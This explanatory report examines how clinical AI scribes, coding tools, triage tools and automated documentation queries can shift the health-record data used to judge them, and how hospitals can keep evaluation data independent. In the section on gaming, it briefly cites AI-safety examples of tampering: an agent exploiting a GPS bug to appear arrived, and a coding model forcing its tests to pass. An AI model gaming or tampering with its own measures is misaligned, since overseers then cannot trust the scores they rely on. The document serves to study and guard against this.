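# Separating write access between AI clinical tools and the data used to evaluate them

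## What independent evaluation data means for a clinical AI tool

Hospitals and clinics use artificial intelligence (AI) tools that draft visit notes, suggest diagnoses and rank patients by urgency. To find out whether such a tool helps patients, a hospital usually checks its electronic health record (EHR), the software and database in which it keeps notes, orders, results, diagnoses and measurements. But the tool also writes to that database. Independent evaluation data are data that the tool can change only by changing patients' care or health. Separating write access means judging the tool by independent data.

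Suppose a hospital buys a tool that suggests diagnoses its doctors have left out of the chart. Fifty patients die there in the year before the purchase, and fifty in the year after. The hospital's risk-adjusted death rate divides actual deaths by the number a statistical model expects, given how sick the patients look on paper. The added diagnoses make them look sicker, so expected deaths rise from 40 to 50. The ratio falls from 1.25 to 1.00, and by this measure the hospital goes from worse than average to average.

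Something similar happened at Robert Packer Hospital in Pennsylvania, with trainee doctors in the tool's place. *Resident-Led Clinical Documentation Improvement in Cardiology* (Raut, Bajpai and Pamula, 2026) describes a six-month drive in which residents learned which conditions the risk model counts and senior residents reviewed the notes. The cardiology service's ratio of actual to expected deaths fell from 1.40 to 0.97. Raut and colleagues state that neither treatment nor actual mortality changed, but they report no death counts and had no comparison group. If deaths per patient held steady, expected deaths per patient must have risen by about 44%. That is a large increase given that the share of stays with a recorded complication or coexisting illness rose only eight points, from 41% to 49%. Changes in documentation may well explain most of the fall in the ratio, but the published figures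 are not enough to determine how much. Raut and colleagues suggest automated prompts in the EHR to sustain the gains.

*Did hospital mortality in England change from 2005 to 2010?* reports that adjusted hospital mortality in England improved by 24% over five and a half years, partly because fewer patients died and partly because expected deaths rose. Some of that rise came from hospitals coding more coexisting illnesses.

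### From the visit to the score

A diagnosis goes through several steps before it reaches a quality score. *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a briefing by the US Government Accountability Office, describes the usual sequence. The clinician writes up the visit. A medical coder reads the note and assigns standardized codes for the diagnoses and services, and those codes go on the insurance claim, the hospital's request for payment. Raut and colleagues explain that a coder may submit a diagnosis only if the clinical team has clearly documented it, even if the laboratory results make it obvious. Quality measures, the scores that insurers, regulators and hospitals use to compare care, then draw on the claims or directly on fields in the electronic health record (EHR).

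AI tools are now used at several points in this sequence. Documentation tools are used at the start, and the best known is the ambient scribe, which *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment* defines as a tool that records the conversation between patient and clinician, with consent, and turns it into a draft note for the clinician to review, edit and sign. Coding tools read the finished record and suggest codes to the coder, and some newer ones assign codes themselves. Triage tools recommend how urgently each patient arriving in the emergency department needs attention. GAO cites American Medical Association surveys in which the share of clinicians using AI for documentation or coding rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026.

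### Independence as a condition on causes

The diagnosis tool can improve the hospital's death ratio in two ways. It may remind a doctor of a kidney problem, and the doctor may then lower a drug dose and prevent a death. Or, after the same reminder, the doctor may only record the problem in the note. Once a coder codes it, the model's count of expected deaths rises, and the ratio improves even though the patient's treatment hasn't changed.

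A metric is independent of a clinical AI tool when the tool can affect it only by changing patients' care or health. If the tool can change the metric through the record alone, the metric is not independent. An effect that passes through the record is still legitimate if it also passes through care, as when the tool adds a diagnosis to the record and a doctor reads it and treats the patient.

Let M(t, h) be the metric, where t is 1 when the tool is on and 0 when it is off, and h is everything that happens to the patients, both treatment and health. The metric is independent if M(1, h) = M(0, h) for every h. In other words, if the patients, treatments and outcomes stay the same, switching the tool on must not change the metric. A count of deaths meets this condition, but the death ratio does not, because switching the tool on changes its denominator.

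The same notation shows what goes wrong in an ordinary before-and-after comparison. If h₁ is what happens to patients with the tool and h₀ what happens without it, then

M(1, h₁) − M(0, h₀) = [M(1, h₁) − M(0, h₁)] + [M(0, h₁) − M(0, h₀)].

The left side is the change the hospital sees, assuming nothing else has changed. The first bracket is the part due to recording, and the second is the part due to care, which is what the hospital wanted to know. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) uses a related idea to train AI systems, crediting a system only with the effect that travels along permitted causal paths. Nobody observes M(0, h₁), the score the hospital would have had if the tool had changed care but not the record, so the hospital cannot separate the two parts. With an independent metric, the first bracket is zero, so the whole change comes from care.

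Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) point out in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that in causal diagrams of this sort, X cannot influence Y if no path runs from X to Y, but a path shows only that X might influence Y. Ruling out every record-only path therefore shows that the tool cannot influence the metric through the record alone. If such a path exists, the evaluator still has to measure how much the tool influences the metric through it.

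Random assignment does not remove the bias that arises when a treatment changes the error in how its outcome is measured. *Methods in causal inference. Part 3* (Bulbulia, 2024) illustrates this bias with an example from history. Societies that believe in powerful gods might keep records that inflate their own complexity, and so look more complex than equally complex neighbours. *Methods in causal inference. Part 4* describes the same bias in an experiment and notes that it is not confounding, which randomization would remove, because the treatment and outcome share no common cause. A trial that randomly gave half a hospital's doctors a diagnosis tool and then compared death ratios would reproduce the error.

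### Four classes of data

The tool writes some of the evaluation data directly. A diagnosis drafted by an AI scribe is a direct write even after the clinician signs the note, because the words came from the tool. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, cite a study at Texas Oncology in which the use of ambient scribes coincided with a rise from 3.0 to 4.1 documented diagnoses per visit. Such text can also spread from one tool to another. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, planted unsupported "possible" diagnoses in old hospital notes and had a language model summarize each stay. The summaries repeated the planted diagnosis about a quarter of the time when it was one that often accompanies the patient's main illness, and 16% of the time when it was not. Standard quality scores for the summaries did not register the difference. The insertions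 were artificial and the notes predate AI scribes, so those rates are a poor guide to any hospital today, but the experiment shows that a language model can carry an unsupported diagnosis from a note into a summary.

Other data are written to the record indirectly, by a person whom the tool has prompted. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include employees of the diagnostics company Danaher, studied a tool in three emergency departments that recommends an urgency level from 1 to 5. The nurse decides the level and may disagree with the tool. After the departments adopted it, the share of visits at the two least urgent levels rose from 23.9% to 35.4%. That share could change even if arriving patients were just as ill as before. Median time in the department also fell, from 311 minutes to 292, but this more likely reflects a change in care,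 because nurses sent more patients to fast-track areas.

Data in the third class are only partly independent. A laboratory analyser produces a blood result, and no scribe or prompt can alter the value, but a prompt can change who has the test. Suppose 100 patients have a test and average 3.0. A tool then prompts doctors to test 100 healthier patients, who average 1.0. The hospital's average falls to 2.0, although no patient's health has improved. Ordering a test is normally considered care, but under the definition above it has to count as measurement unless it leads to different treatment. Otherwise, the definition would miss this way of changing the average.

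The pattern of testing itself carries a lot of information. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) cites work on some 42.9 million hospital stays in which models that saw only administrative data and care-team activity, with no laboratory values, vital signs or notes, came close to published results for models with the full record. Clinicians order tests when they suspect something, so a tool that changes their suspicions also changes which test results exist.

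Last come data that the tool can change only through care, and the plainest is whether a patient is alive a year later.

These classes depend on both the tool and the data, so the same field can change class when the hospital buys a different tool. For example, a scribe that only drafts text cannot affect a blood pressure reading from a bedside monitor, but a tool that prompts nurses to take a second reading has some influence over the data.

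### Why nobody has to cheat

A clinical AI tool that can affect its own evaluation data can produce a misleading score even if neither the tool nor anyone who sells or uses it wants one. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), a formal treatment of intention in AI systems, makes the underlying point that a system can cause only what lies downstream of its decisions, "intentionally or otherwise".

Suppose a vendor tunes a scribe on the drafts that clinicians accept with few edits. If clinicians prefer notes that leave nothing out, the scribe will come to list more conditions. Clinicians do seem to value completeness. *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era* found that many valued the tools more for completeness and coding support than for speed. Revenue is another incentive to list more conditions. Dai and colleagues quote the vendor Ambience Healthcare on how its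 platform "drives revenue-cycle performance", but add that more codes need not mean false codes, since busy clinicians often leave out real conditions. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) compared adopters of AI scribes with non-adopters at one health system and found that adopters billed for more work. It remains unclear whether those doctors provided more care or coded it differently, as UCSF, the university where they work, acknowledged in its announcement.

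Economists call the general pattern Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once a government uses them to steer policy. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

AI researchers distinguish between gaming a measure, where a system scores well by doing something the measure rewards but its designers did not want, and tampering, where the system interferes with the measurement itself. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, appears to have arrived, and stops driving. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, give the example of a coding model that forces its tests to pass instead of completing the task. They treat tampering as a type of gaming, so usage varies.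 *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) further separates interference with data collection from changes to the formula that computes the score. Adding a diagnosis falls under data collection because it changes the inputs to the formula for expected deaths but not the formula itself.

A tool that reminds a doctor of a true diagnosis has the same causal structure as tampering, though the word is harsh for such a case. *REALab* (2020), a study of tampering problems, describes them as especially likely where feedback depends on a large, complicated system and people struggle to tell whether it is working as intended. Hospital coding fits that description fairly well.

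Hospitals can also game a death rate, even when the data is independent. Shine (2012) warns in *Risk-Adjusted Mortality* that a hospital with a poor ratio may be tempted to limit access for very ill patients, so that fewer people die there. The score is then misleading even though the death count is correct and the hospital cannot lower it by changing records alone.

### Separation of duties

Accountants have long dealt with a version of this problem through separation of duties, under which one person orders the goods, another signs for the delivery, and a third counts the stock in the warehouse. Computer security researchers adopted the rule, most influentially in a 1987 model by David Clark and David Wilson, who held that commercial systems need protection against wrong data more than against leaks. *Commercial Security* explains their view that stock lists and ledgers have a physical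 counterpart, so someone can count the actual stock and compare it with the computer's records.

Two parts of this also apply to hospitals. The party being evaluated should not write the data used to evaluate it, and someone should check the record against what actually happened.

The rest of the accounting approach transfers badly to clinical AI. Separation of duties assumes that the second person forms a separate judgment, but a clinician signing an AI scribe's draft starts from the scribe's words. Access permissions block direct writes by a tool, but they don't stop it from prompting a nurse or doctor to enter the data by hand. Audit logs can record who made an entry without recording who or what suggested it. Separation of duties also works best when the two people have different interests, whereas the doctor, coder and hospital may all gain from a fuller list of diagnoses. And auditors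 often can't recheck the original facts about a patient the way an accountant can recount stock in a warehouse. They can confirm a year later that a patient died, but they can't go back and examine how sick she was on the day she arrived.

### Independent does not mean accurate

Evaluation data can be wrong even when the tool has no way to influence it. Death records contain mistakes, and some patients never return their surveys. Bulbulia shows that errors unrelated to the treatment still distort estimates of a real effect. These errors often, but not always, make the effect look smaller, so a useful tool may look useless even on independent data.

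At Robert Packer Hospital, laboratory data had shown acute kidney injury that nobody had recorded as a diagnosis. If the residents added only true diagnoses, the later ratio was more accurate than the earlier one. It was still not evidence of better care, because the way it was measured had changed between the two readings.

Data can also be accurate but unsuited to the question being evaluated. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument using driverless cars. California required companies to report each time a test car's automated system disengaged. Those reports could be completely accurate and still not provide a way to rank the companies by safety, because each company chose its own roads and conditions. Similarly, hospitals produce insurance claims to get paid rather than to support evaluation.

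## How AI tools write to the health record

An ambient scribe turns a conversation into a signed note in several steps, and much of what it produces along the way never enters the patient's chart. Microsoft's manuals for its scribe, Dragon Copilot, describe most of these steps. The details vary by product and by hospital, since hospitals can switch features on or off.

### One visit, step by step

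Suppose a doctor is about to see a patient with a cough. Her hospital uses Epic's record system, and her note template has empty sections for the AI scribe to fill. Microsoft's *Dragon Copilot for Epic quick start guide* lists four: the history of the illness, the physical exam, the test results, and the assessment and plan, where she gives her diagnosis and what she plans to do about it. She asks for the patient's consent and starts recording on her phone.

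After a clinician records a conversation, Dragon Copilot transcribes it, drafts a note in her preferred style and lists any orders she mentioned, according to Microsoft's *Introduction to Dragon Copilot*. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about Dragon Copilot* says the company keeps the audio and transcript for up to 90 days. Its *Dragon Copilot experience for nurses FAQs* gives the same period in one answer, but says in another that Microsoft discards the audio after processing. Either way, a nurse can't play the recording back. Only she can read the transcript, and only during her current shift. Nuance's *Dragon Copilot FAQs (nurse managers)* says her manager has no access to it. The transcript doesn't automatically become part of the legal medical record, so an auditor who questions an entry six months later may have nothing to compare it with.

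In the standalone version of Dragon Copilot, the doctor reviews the draft before transferring it to the electronic health record (EHR). In the embedded version, Microsoft delivers the draft straight into an unsigned note in the EHR before the doctor has read it, and she edits it there. She can also record more and send the new text to the same note. At Sharp HealthCare in California, updated sections then appear with a green highlight, according to Sharp Informatics' *Dragon Copilot FAQ* (2026).

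Once a clinician edits and signs a note drafted by the software, it becomes the clinician's note, and later readers can't tell which words the software wrote unless the hospital labels them. Dragon Copilot keeps versions of the draft so that clinicians can check changes, but Microsoft's 90-day retention limit also applies to draft content.

The software can also propose diagnoses. Microsoft's *Diagnosis specificity* describes a feature that reads the drafted note and, if it finds enough support, suggests a more specific diagnosis with reasons. The doctor can click to replace her wording, and in integrated versions she clicks again to update the EHR. Because the same product drafted the note, a mistake in the draft could be used to support the suggestion.

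Orders follow a separate route. Microsoft's *Manage orders* explains that the software picks out instructions spoken during the visit, such as a request for a blood test. The EHR matches each one to an item on the hospital's order menu, and the doctor places the order. Finally, a coder or a coding tool reads the signed note.

### Permission to write and permission to propose

Software with permission to write can save a value in the record by itself, while software with permission to propose can only show the value to a person, who decides whether to save it. Most clinical features in the 2026 products only propose values. Abridge (2026), whose scribe is used by more than 300 health systems, announced in June that its software drafts notes, nursing charts, billing codes and orders for a clinician to review. Becker's Hospital Review's *Oracle Health expands clinical AI agent* describes a scribe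 that drafts orders for laboratory tests, scans, prescriptions and referrals, and Oracle has since added suggested billing codes. A federal review, ASPE's *Transcript-Cited GenAI Payment Model for Care Coordination Environmental Scan* (2026), found that newer tools can fill in orders, diagnosis codes and billing codes from a transcript, and that clinicians have to verify the output.

Epic released its own scribe, which drafts notes and queues orders, in February 2026. According to Digital Health's *Epic announces the launch of native AI charting tool*, Microsoft supplies the transcription and some components of the note, and Epic's software assembles the final version. A note under one doctor's name can therefore contain the output of two companies' software. Epic also planned to link each assessment to a diagnosis on the problem list, the record of a patient's conditions, without adding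 new entries to the list.

Software comes closest to writing to the health record unaided when it assigns billing codes. More than 200 organizations use an Epic tool to "automate professional billing coding", and Epic did not mention a human check on the codes in its announcement.

AI scribes now produce numbers as well as prose. Nurses chart repeated observations in flowsheets, which are grids with a row for each item and a column for each time. In Microsoft's nursing version, a nurse talks through her assessment and the software fills in the matching fields, including vital signs, pain scores, fluid intake and output, wounds, restraints and the scale for alcohol withdrawal. Nobody else sees the values until she files them. If she forgets something, she can make a second recording and adjust its time to match the first assessment, so the charted time may differ from the time she spoke. After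 filing, she can no longer see the highlighting or the view that traced the values to their source. Epic's equivalent was live at 11 health systems by August 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026).

Permissions alone are a poor guide to how much a tool influences the record, because its influence also depends on what happens when the clinician does nothing. Suggested diagnoses and embedded drafts both count as proposals, but a suggested diagnosis enters the note only if she accepts it, while a drafted sentence stays in the note she signs unless she removes it.

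An AI tool can also base its next proposal on a value that a clinician has accepted. Abridge describes using what a nurse records at the bedside to prepare notes and discussion topics for the next clinician. This is convenient, but if the nurse's entry is wrong, the next clinician may see the error in both the chart and the draft note prepared for her, and take the second appearance as confirmation.

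### Does clinician review break the path?

Clinician review keeps an AI tool from influencing the health record only if, for a given visit, the clinician would have signed the same note whatever the tool's draft contained. Vendors stress that a clinician reviews everything, but that doesn't show that this condition is met. A researcher could test it by giving clinicians different drafts of the same visit, giving some no draft, and comparing the notes they sign.

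The two largest studies here measure how much the final note differs from the draft. When a doctor changes 9% of the words, her edits show which words she rejected, but she might not have written the other 91% herself.

That 9% is the median in a pilot at the University of California, Davis, where 31 doctors volunteered to use a scribe in July and August 2024 and produced 7,545 notes. Taylor, Jost and colleagues calculated it in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* from the vendor's count of added, deleted and substituted words. Because of technical problems, the vendor could supply note-by-note figures for only 960 notes. Doctors left 143 of those (14.9%) unedited. Individual doctors changed between 1.9% and 69.3% of the words on average.

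A clinician may leave a draft note unedited because they read it and found nothing to change. The percentage of words changed is also a crude measure of review. Deleting a false "diabetes" from a 300-word note changes about a third of one percent of the words, but it can keep a wrong diagnosis out of the patient's record.

Doctors in the pilot also rated 356 drafts from their own visits. Omissions were the most common error, appearing in 18% of those drafts. Another 11.5% contained invented information, and 9.3% contained real details from the visit that the scribe had wrongly included or attributed to the wrong person. In 19 drafts (5.3%), a doctor found an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes. Another, with a milder error, listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's.

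These figures are for drafts, and they probably exclude many of the errors most likely to remain in signed notes, because a doctor who overlooks an error when rating a draft would probably overlook it when signing too. The raters were also early adopters, and they assessed under 5% of the notes.

In *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds*, Verma (2026) had physicians check AI notes from five simulated intensive-care cases against transcripts, which avoided relying on doctors' memories. On average, the notes omitted 15.5% of the clinical details and added unsupported ones at a rate of 2.6%. Omissions fell from 21.6% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 9.3% with its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models are now well out of date, so current scribes may do much better.

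Omissions can push an evaluation score in the opposite direction from added diagnoses. If the scribe leaves out a patient's heart failure and the doctor doesn't notice, the patient looks healthier in the record than she is. A hospital's risk-adjusted death rate could then rise even though its care hasn't changed.

*Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger set of edits, from the University of California, Irvine. It pairs 62,811 sections of AI drafts with the same sections of the final notes, from outpatient clinics that used two vendors' scribes. Clinicians dropped 216,199 draft sentences, reworded 52,542 and inserted 165,939 new ones. A heavily rewritten sentence counts as one dropped and one inserted. Clinicians did much more than approve the drafts, but the researchers don't report how many sentences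 were left alone. They also excluded sections in which the clinician's text was empty, which may have removed cases where a clinician deleted the whole draft section.

Zhou and colleagues mainly asked whether clinicians' edits make drafts more or less certain. "Pneumonia" and "possible pneumonia" express different degrees of certainty, and a coder may treat them differently. In the passages they reworded, clinicians removed 6,990 hedging terms and added 10,381. The researchers conclude that editing tends to make notes less certain.

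The evidence that clinicians were correcting overconfidence is weaker than the totals suggest. Their replacement text was about 43% longer than the original, going by the study's averages, and had about 49% more hedges, so the number of hedges per word barely changed. The study also counted "or" and "if" as hedges. Some edits look like corrections of overconfidence, such as the 71 times a clinician changed "likely" to "possibly". But about 90% of sections had no hedging change in their reworded passages. Clinicians may have adjusted the certainty of those sections by deleting or adding whole sentences, which the study did not compare.

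The Irvine data also provide weak evidence that the choice of scribe affects the final text. After editing, 10.9% of one vendor's sections had hedges in their reworded passages, compared with 10.2% of the other's. The difference is small, and Zhou and colleagues did not adjust for possible differences in which specialties used each vendor.

A study reported in RT's *AI Scribe Tools Inferior to Human Clinician Notes* comes closer to the comparison an evaluator needs. It used audio recordings of standardized patient visits to compare notes from 11 scribe tools with notes from 18 clinicians, and the tools' notes scored lower in all ten areas of quality. This is a reason to review drafts carefully, but the study can't show how much of a poor draft remains after review.

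A doctor's review removes some errors from an AI draft, but the share it removes is unknown. A careful doctor may remove nearly all of them. Others change very little, according to the Davis figures, and Microsoft lists over-reliance on generated text as a concern. Until someone runs the comparison with different drafts, an evaluator should keep treating a signed AI draft as a direct write.

### Triage levels and circular accuracy

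The problem is easier to see in triage, where the entry is a single number. With the tool that Levin and colleagues studied, the nurse sees a recommended urgency level and then decides. Suppose a hospital with a similar tool measures accuracy by how often the nurse's final level matches the recommendation. The nurse may have chosen that level partly because of the recommendation, in which case the hospital would be evaluating the tool against data that the tool had influenced.

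The size of the error depends on how often she defers. Let a be the share of patients on whom she and the tool would have agreed anyway, and let d be the share of the remaining patients for whom she switches to the tool's level after seeing it. If she never abandons a level on which they already agreed, then

observed agreement = a + (1 − a)d.

If a clinician and the tool would have independently chosen the same level for 60% of patients, and she accepts the tool's level in half of the other cases, observed agreement rises to 80% even though the tool's recommendations are no better. If she always accepts the tool's level, agreement reaches 100%, even for a tool that picks levels at random. A hospital that later retrains the tool on the recorded levels will partly be training it on its own output.

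The hospital can remove the circularity by having the nurse record her level before she sees the tool's recommendation. Agreement then measures how closely the tool matches the nurses. That is useful to know, but it isn't accuracy, because a tool would score higher by repeating the nurses' mistakes than by avoiding them.

A better test is how many patients at the two least urgent levels died within a week or needed intensive care. The departments that Levin and colleagues studied put a larger share of visits at those levels after adopting their tool, and these counts would help show whether the additional patients could safely wait. Hospital admission is a weaker test, because a doctor who sees a high urgency level may admit the patient more readily. Death within a week doesn't have that problem, but few patients die so soon, so the hospital would need data from a great many visits.

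Even good outcome data can mislead once staff act on the tool's recommendations. Suppose the tool correctly flags a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. She gets antibiotics within the hour and goes home two days later. The flag may have saved her life, but her outcome makes it look as though the tool exaggerated how urgent her case was.

The hospital should first run the tool silently, storing its recommendations where staff can't see them, and compare them with what later happens to the patients. That tests whether the tool can recognize urgent cases. To find out whether it improves care, the hospital can then show staff the recommendations during randomly chosen weeks and compare deaths in those weeks with deaths in the other weeks, counting all arriving patients regardless of the urgency level the nurse gave them.

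## Documentation queries: how prompts to clinicians change the data

Hospitals questioned doctors about their notes long before AI could help. A specialist reads the chart, looks for diagnoses that seem missing, vague or unsupported, and asks the doctor to clarify. American hospitals call this work clinical documentation integrity and each question a query. Hospitals need queries because medical coders are not allowed to infer a diagnosis. Brian Murphy, in *Is a computer-generated nudge a query?*, recalls that harried physicians tended to ask coders to "just tell me what to write", and that the federal Medicare agency left the rules for queries to professional associations.

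Software now does much of the searching. *AKASA Launches Autonomous Mid-Cycle AI for Inpatient Coding and CDI* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the vendor AKASA has automated inpatient coding and documentation review, which its software completes in under 90 seconds. *Abridge Enters the Mid-Revenue Cycle with Pre-Bill AI* (Pennic, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the scribe company Abridge launched a tool that checks hospital claims against the bedside conversation before the bill goes out.

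A diagnosis that a doctor adds in answer to a query is an indirect write.

### One query, from trigger to code

The April 2026 draft of ACDIS/AHIMA's *Guidelines for Achieving a Compliant Query Practice (2026)* includes an example in which a specialist verbally questions a doctor about a patient with pneumonia. The patient's oxygen saturation is 88% on room air, she is taking up to 32 breaths a minute, and the admission note describes marked breathlessness. The doctor has ordered oxygen but has written only "pneumonia".

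Suppose software handles the same case. It scans the notes and results, and the low saturation and fast breathing match one of its triggers. It sends the doctor a message that lists the findings and where each appears in the record, with a question about which condition she is treating. The options are acute hypoxic respiratory failure (too little oxygen in the blood), "other", with a text box, and "unable to determine". She clicks the first, and a coder then adds the code. The patient's oxygen treatment does not change after the query.

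Under the ACDIS/AHIMA draft, that click can be enough to support a code. If the hospital keeps the properly answered and signed query in the permanent health record, the doctor doesn't have to repeat the diagnosis anywhere else. If the hospital instead stores queries in separate business records, the doctor writes the answer into her notes. Someone who later reads only the chart, or a log of who edited it, may then see a diagnosis under her name but not the question that prompted it. The wording may not be hers either. At Houston Methodist, a Texas hospital system, the reply opens with introductory text that the clinician can add to, revise or delete, as *Coding and CDI Queries Get a New Look* explains to staff. An evaluator therefore needs the queries as well as the chart.

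### What the 2026 guidelines require

Two professional associations write the rules: ACDIS (the Association of Clinical Documentation Integrity Specialists) and AHIMA (the American Health Information Management Association). In August 2026 they published the final version of *Guidelines for Achieving a Compliant Query Practice* (2026), which offers recommended practice, not legal or compliance advice. It replaces all earlier editions, and close to 200 individuals and groups commented on the draft, according to Hendren (2026), in *Note from the ACDIS Director*. The draft explains the rules at length. HCC Buddy's *The 2026 ACDIS/AHIMA query standard is final* (2026), a summary from a small coding-software site, reports that the final version kept the section on AI and other technology and the core requirements for a fair query. Some wording may have changed.

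The draft counts a message as a query if it presents a clinician with a specific diagnosis or documentation option for a specific patient, whatever the vendor calls it and wherever it appears on the screen. Reference material that doesn't steer the clinician towards an answer for that patient is not a query. In doubtful cases, the hospital should assume the message is a query. Microsoft's feature that suggests a more specific diagnosis, with a button to accept it, appears to qualify.

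Vendors have had reasons to prefer a narrower definition of a query. Erica Remer, an emergency physician and documentation consultant, writes in ICD10monitor's *Artificial Intelligence Documentation Prompts Must be Compliant, Too* that representatives of several companies resisted calling their real-time alerts queries. The 2022 guidelines, in effect when she wrote, already covered prompts from AI. ICD10monitor's *A Critical Query Practice Brief Comment Period*, a commentary on the 2026 draft, says many companies sell tools that nudge clinicians towards terms a coder can use, and welcomes the draft's clearer wording.

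Murphy points to an older ACDIS/AHIMA paper that separates documentation alerts from clinical alerts, such as a warning that a patient may have sepsis, and exempts the clinical ones from the query rules. The exemption is sensible, since a doctor shouldn't have to work through a multiple-choice form while a patient deteriorates. But a sepsis alert can also lead a doctor to write "sepsis" in the chart, so an evaluator should count it among the prompts that change the data even though the guidelines don't regulate it.

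Most of the rules concern the query itself. A title that the doctor can see must not suggest an answer, so "Respiratory Status" is acceptable and "Query for acute hypoxic respiratory failure" is not. The query must never mention payment, quality measures or the risk that an insurer will refuse the claim. It must also present findings without interpreting them. If a patient's hemoglobin is 10 g/dL, the query should give that number and must not list "anemia" as a finding, because anemia is a diagnosis that the doctor hasn't made yet. Remer applies the same reasoning to a sodium level of 131. The query should report the abnormal level and ask whether there is a corresponding diagnosis, because "an electrolyte disorder" is already a diagnosis.

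A multiple-choice query may list a new diagnosis if the findings support it, but it must also allow a different answer, usually through an "other, please specify" option. Yes/no queries need a third choice such as "unable to determine", and hospitals may not use them to introduce a diagnosis that nobody has documented.

The draft sets no minimum number of options, and one of its model queries offers a single diagnosis, chronic respiratory failure, plus "other explanation". The doctor can accept the diagnosis with a click but has to type to disagree. Queries may include "not clinically significant" as an answer but don't have to. Remer once watched a demonstration in which the software cited a weak heartbeat and a dose of diuretic, then offered only acute systolic heart failure, although three other types of heart failure fitted the same evidence. That prompt would break the draft's rule against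 leaving out answers in a way that could sway the doctor. The respiratory example presumably passes because no other diagnosis fits as well.

AI-generated prompts have to meet all of these standards, and hospitals must not assume that a vendor's product does. Staff should either review the queries before the software sends them or audit its output regularly, and the hospital remains accountable either way. If a doctor's answer to an automated query isn't the one the hospital wanted, a specialist may not send another query by hand to override it unless new evidence has turned up. Remer notes that an earlier version of this rule was hard to apply when the doctor had ignored the prompt or had no way to reject it, because the specialist couldn't tell that the doctor had already considered the question.

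### How many records change

The number of diagnoses a query system adds is roughly

admissions × trigger rate × acceptance rate,

if each query concerns one diagnosis. A hospital with 10,000 admissions, a 12% trigger rate and a 60% acceptance rate sends 1,200 queries, and 720 records gain a diagnosis. That is 7.2% of admissions.

Small software changes can shift this figure substantially. Suppose an update loosens the triggers so that 18% of admissions produce a query, and doctors accept only half of the queries because the new ones are weaker. The total rises to 900. A comparison of the hospital before and after the update would show 180 more recorded diagnoses, even though the patients were equally sick.

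The figure of 720 also includes diagnoses that doctors would have recorded by discharge without a prompt. If those make up a third of the total, the queries added only 480. A hospital could measure this by withholding routine documentation queries from a random share of admissions and comparing how often the diagnosis appears in each group. It should leave clinical alerts on for everyone.

Acceptance also does not show that a diagnosis is correct. A 60% acceptance rate could mean that doctors considered each query and rejected the poor ones, or that they usually clicked the first option to clear their inboxes.

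### Proper queries can still bias the data

A tool that sends queries only when the answer could make the patient look sicker can distort a hospital's data, even if each query follows the rules and each doctor answers truthfully.

Suppose 1,500 of the hospital's patients have a certain condition. Doctors failed to record it for 500 of them and mistakenly recorded it for 500 other patients. A thousand charts are wrong, but the errors cancel, so the hospital's total of 1,500 is correct. A tool then finds all 500 missing diagnoses and sends a fair query about each, and the doctors correctly confirm them all. Only 500 charts are still wrong, but the total has risen to 2,000, a third too high. The queries have made the patient records more accurate but the total less accurate. If the tool had also sent queries about the 500 mistaken diagnoses and the doctors had removed them, the total would have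 stayed at 1,500.

More generally, let m be the number of patients whose condition nobody recorded and f the number with a recorded condition they don't have. The hospital's total is off by f − m. If queries that can only add diagnoses correct a share a of the missing ones, the error becomes

f − (1 − a)m.

Whether this is an improvement depends on the hospital's initial errors. With 500 missing diagnoses and 100 false ones, the total begins 400 too low. Correcting 60% of the missing diagnoses leaves it only 100 too low. As the share corrected rises further, the total passes the true figure, and it is 100 too high once all the missing diagnoses are corrected.

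Querying can be one-sided without breaking the rule against mentioning payment or quality scores. That rule covers the words the doctor sees, while a vendor or hospital decides separately which findings trigger a message. A company that trains its tool on past queries might teach it to look for missing diagnoses just because earlier specialists spent their time on those. The ACDIS/AHIMA draft warns that configuration, training data or design can introduce "directional bias" or put revenue ahead of accuracy. But the faults it tells auditors to look for are leading language, poorly sourced findings and badly built answer options. An auditor could check each of the 500 queries above for all three and find nothing wrong.

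### Counting queries in both directions

An auditor can detect the bias by comparing the number of queries that could remove a diagnosis with the number that could add one. The guidelines already provide for both kinds, and call the first clinical validation. In the draft's example, which is nearly the reverse of the pneumonia case, a doctor has recorded acute respiratory failure, but the patient was taking 12 breaths a minute without strain and her blood gases were close to normal. The query lists those findings and asks whether the doctor has ruled the diagnosis out, can confirm it with further evidence, or has another explanation.

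The auditor should start with every prompt the software sent over some period, including those the vendor calls nudges, and sort them by how their answers could affect the score under evaluation. Adding a coexisting illness may make the patient look sicker, and removing a complication may make the hospital look safer. An answer can also affect the score without adding or removing a diagnosis. In another of the draft's examples, a patient's first chest X-ray was clear and her second, on day two, showed pneumonia. The query is whether she already had it on arrival. If the answer is yes, the diagnosis stays, but the hospital is no longer blamed for it.

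The ratio of queries that could add a diagnosis to queries that could remove one should match the ratio of missing to unsupported diagnoses in the charts. These numbers needn't be equal, because doctors may well leave out more diagnoses than they invent. The hospital can estimate the ratio in the charts by having clinicians who haven't seen the tool's output read a random sample. Suppose they read 300 charts and find 60 missing diagnoses and 30 unsupported ones, a ratio of two to one. If 1,140 of the tool's 1,200 queries could add a diagnosis and 60 could remove one, its ratio is nineteen to one, which is weighted much more toward additions than the errors in the charts justify.

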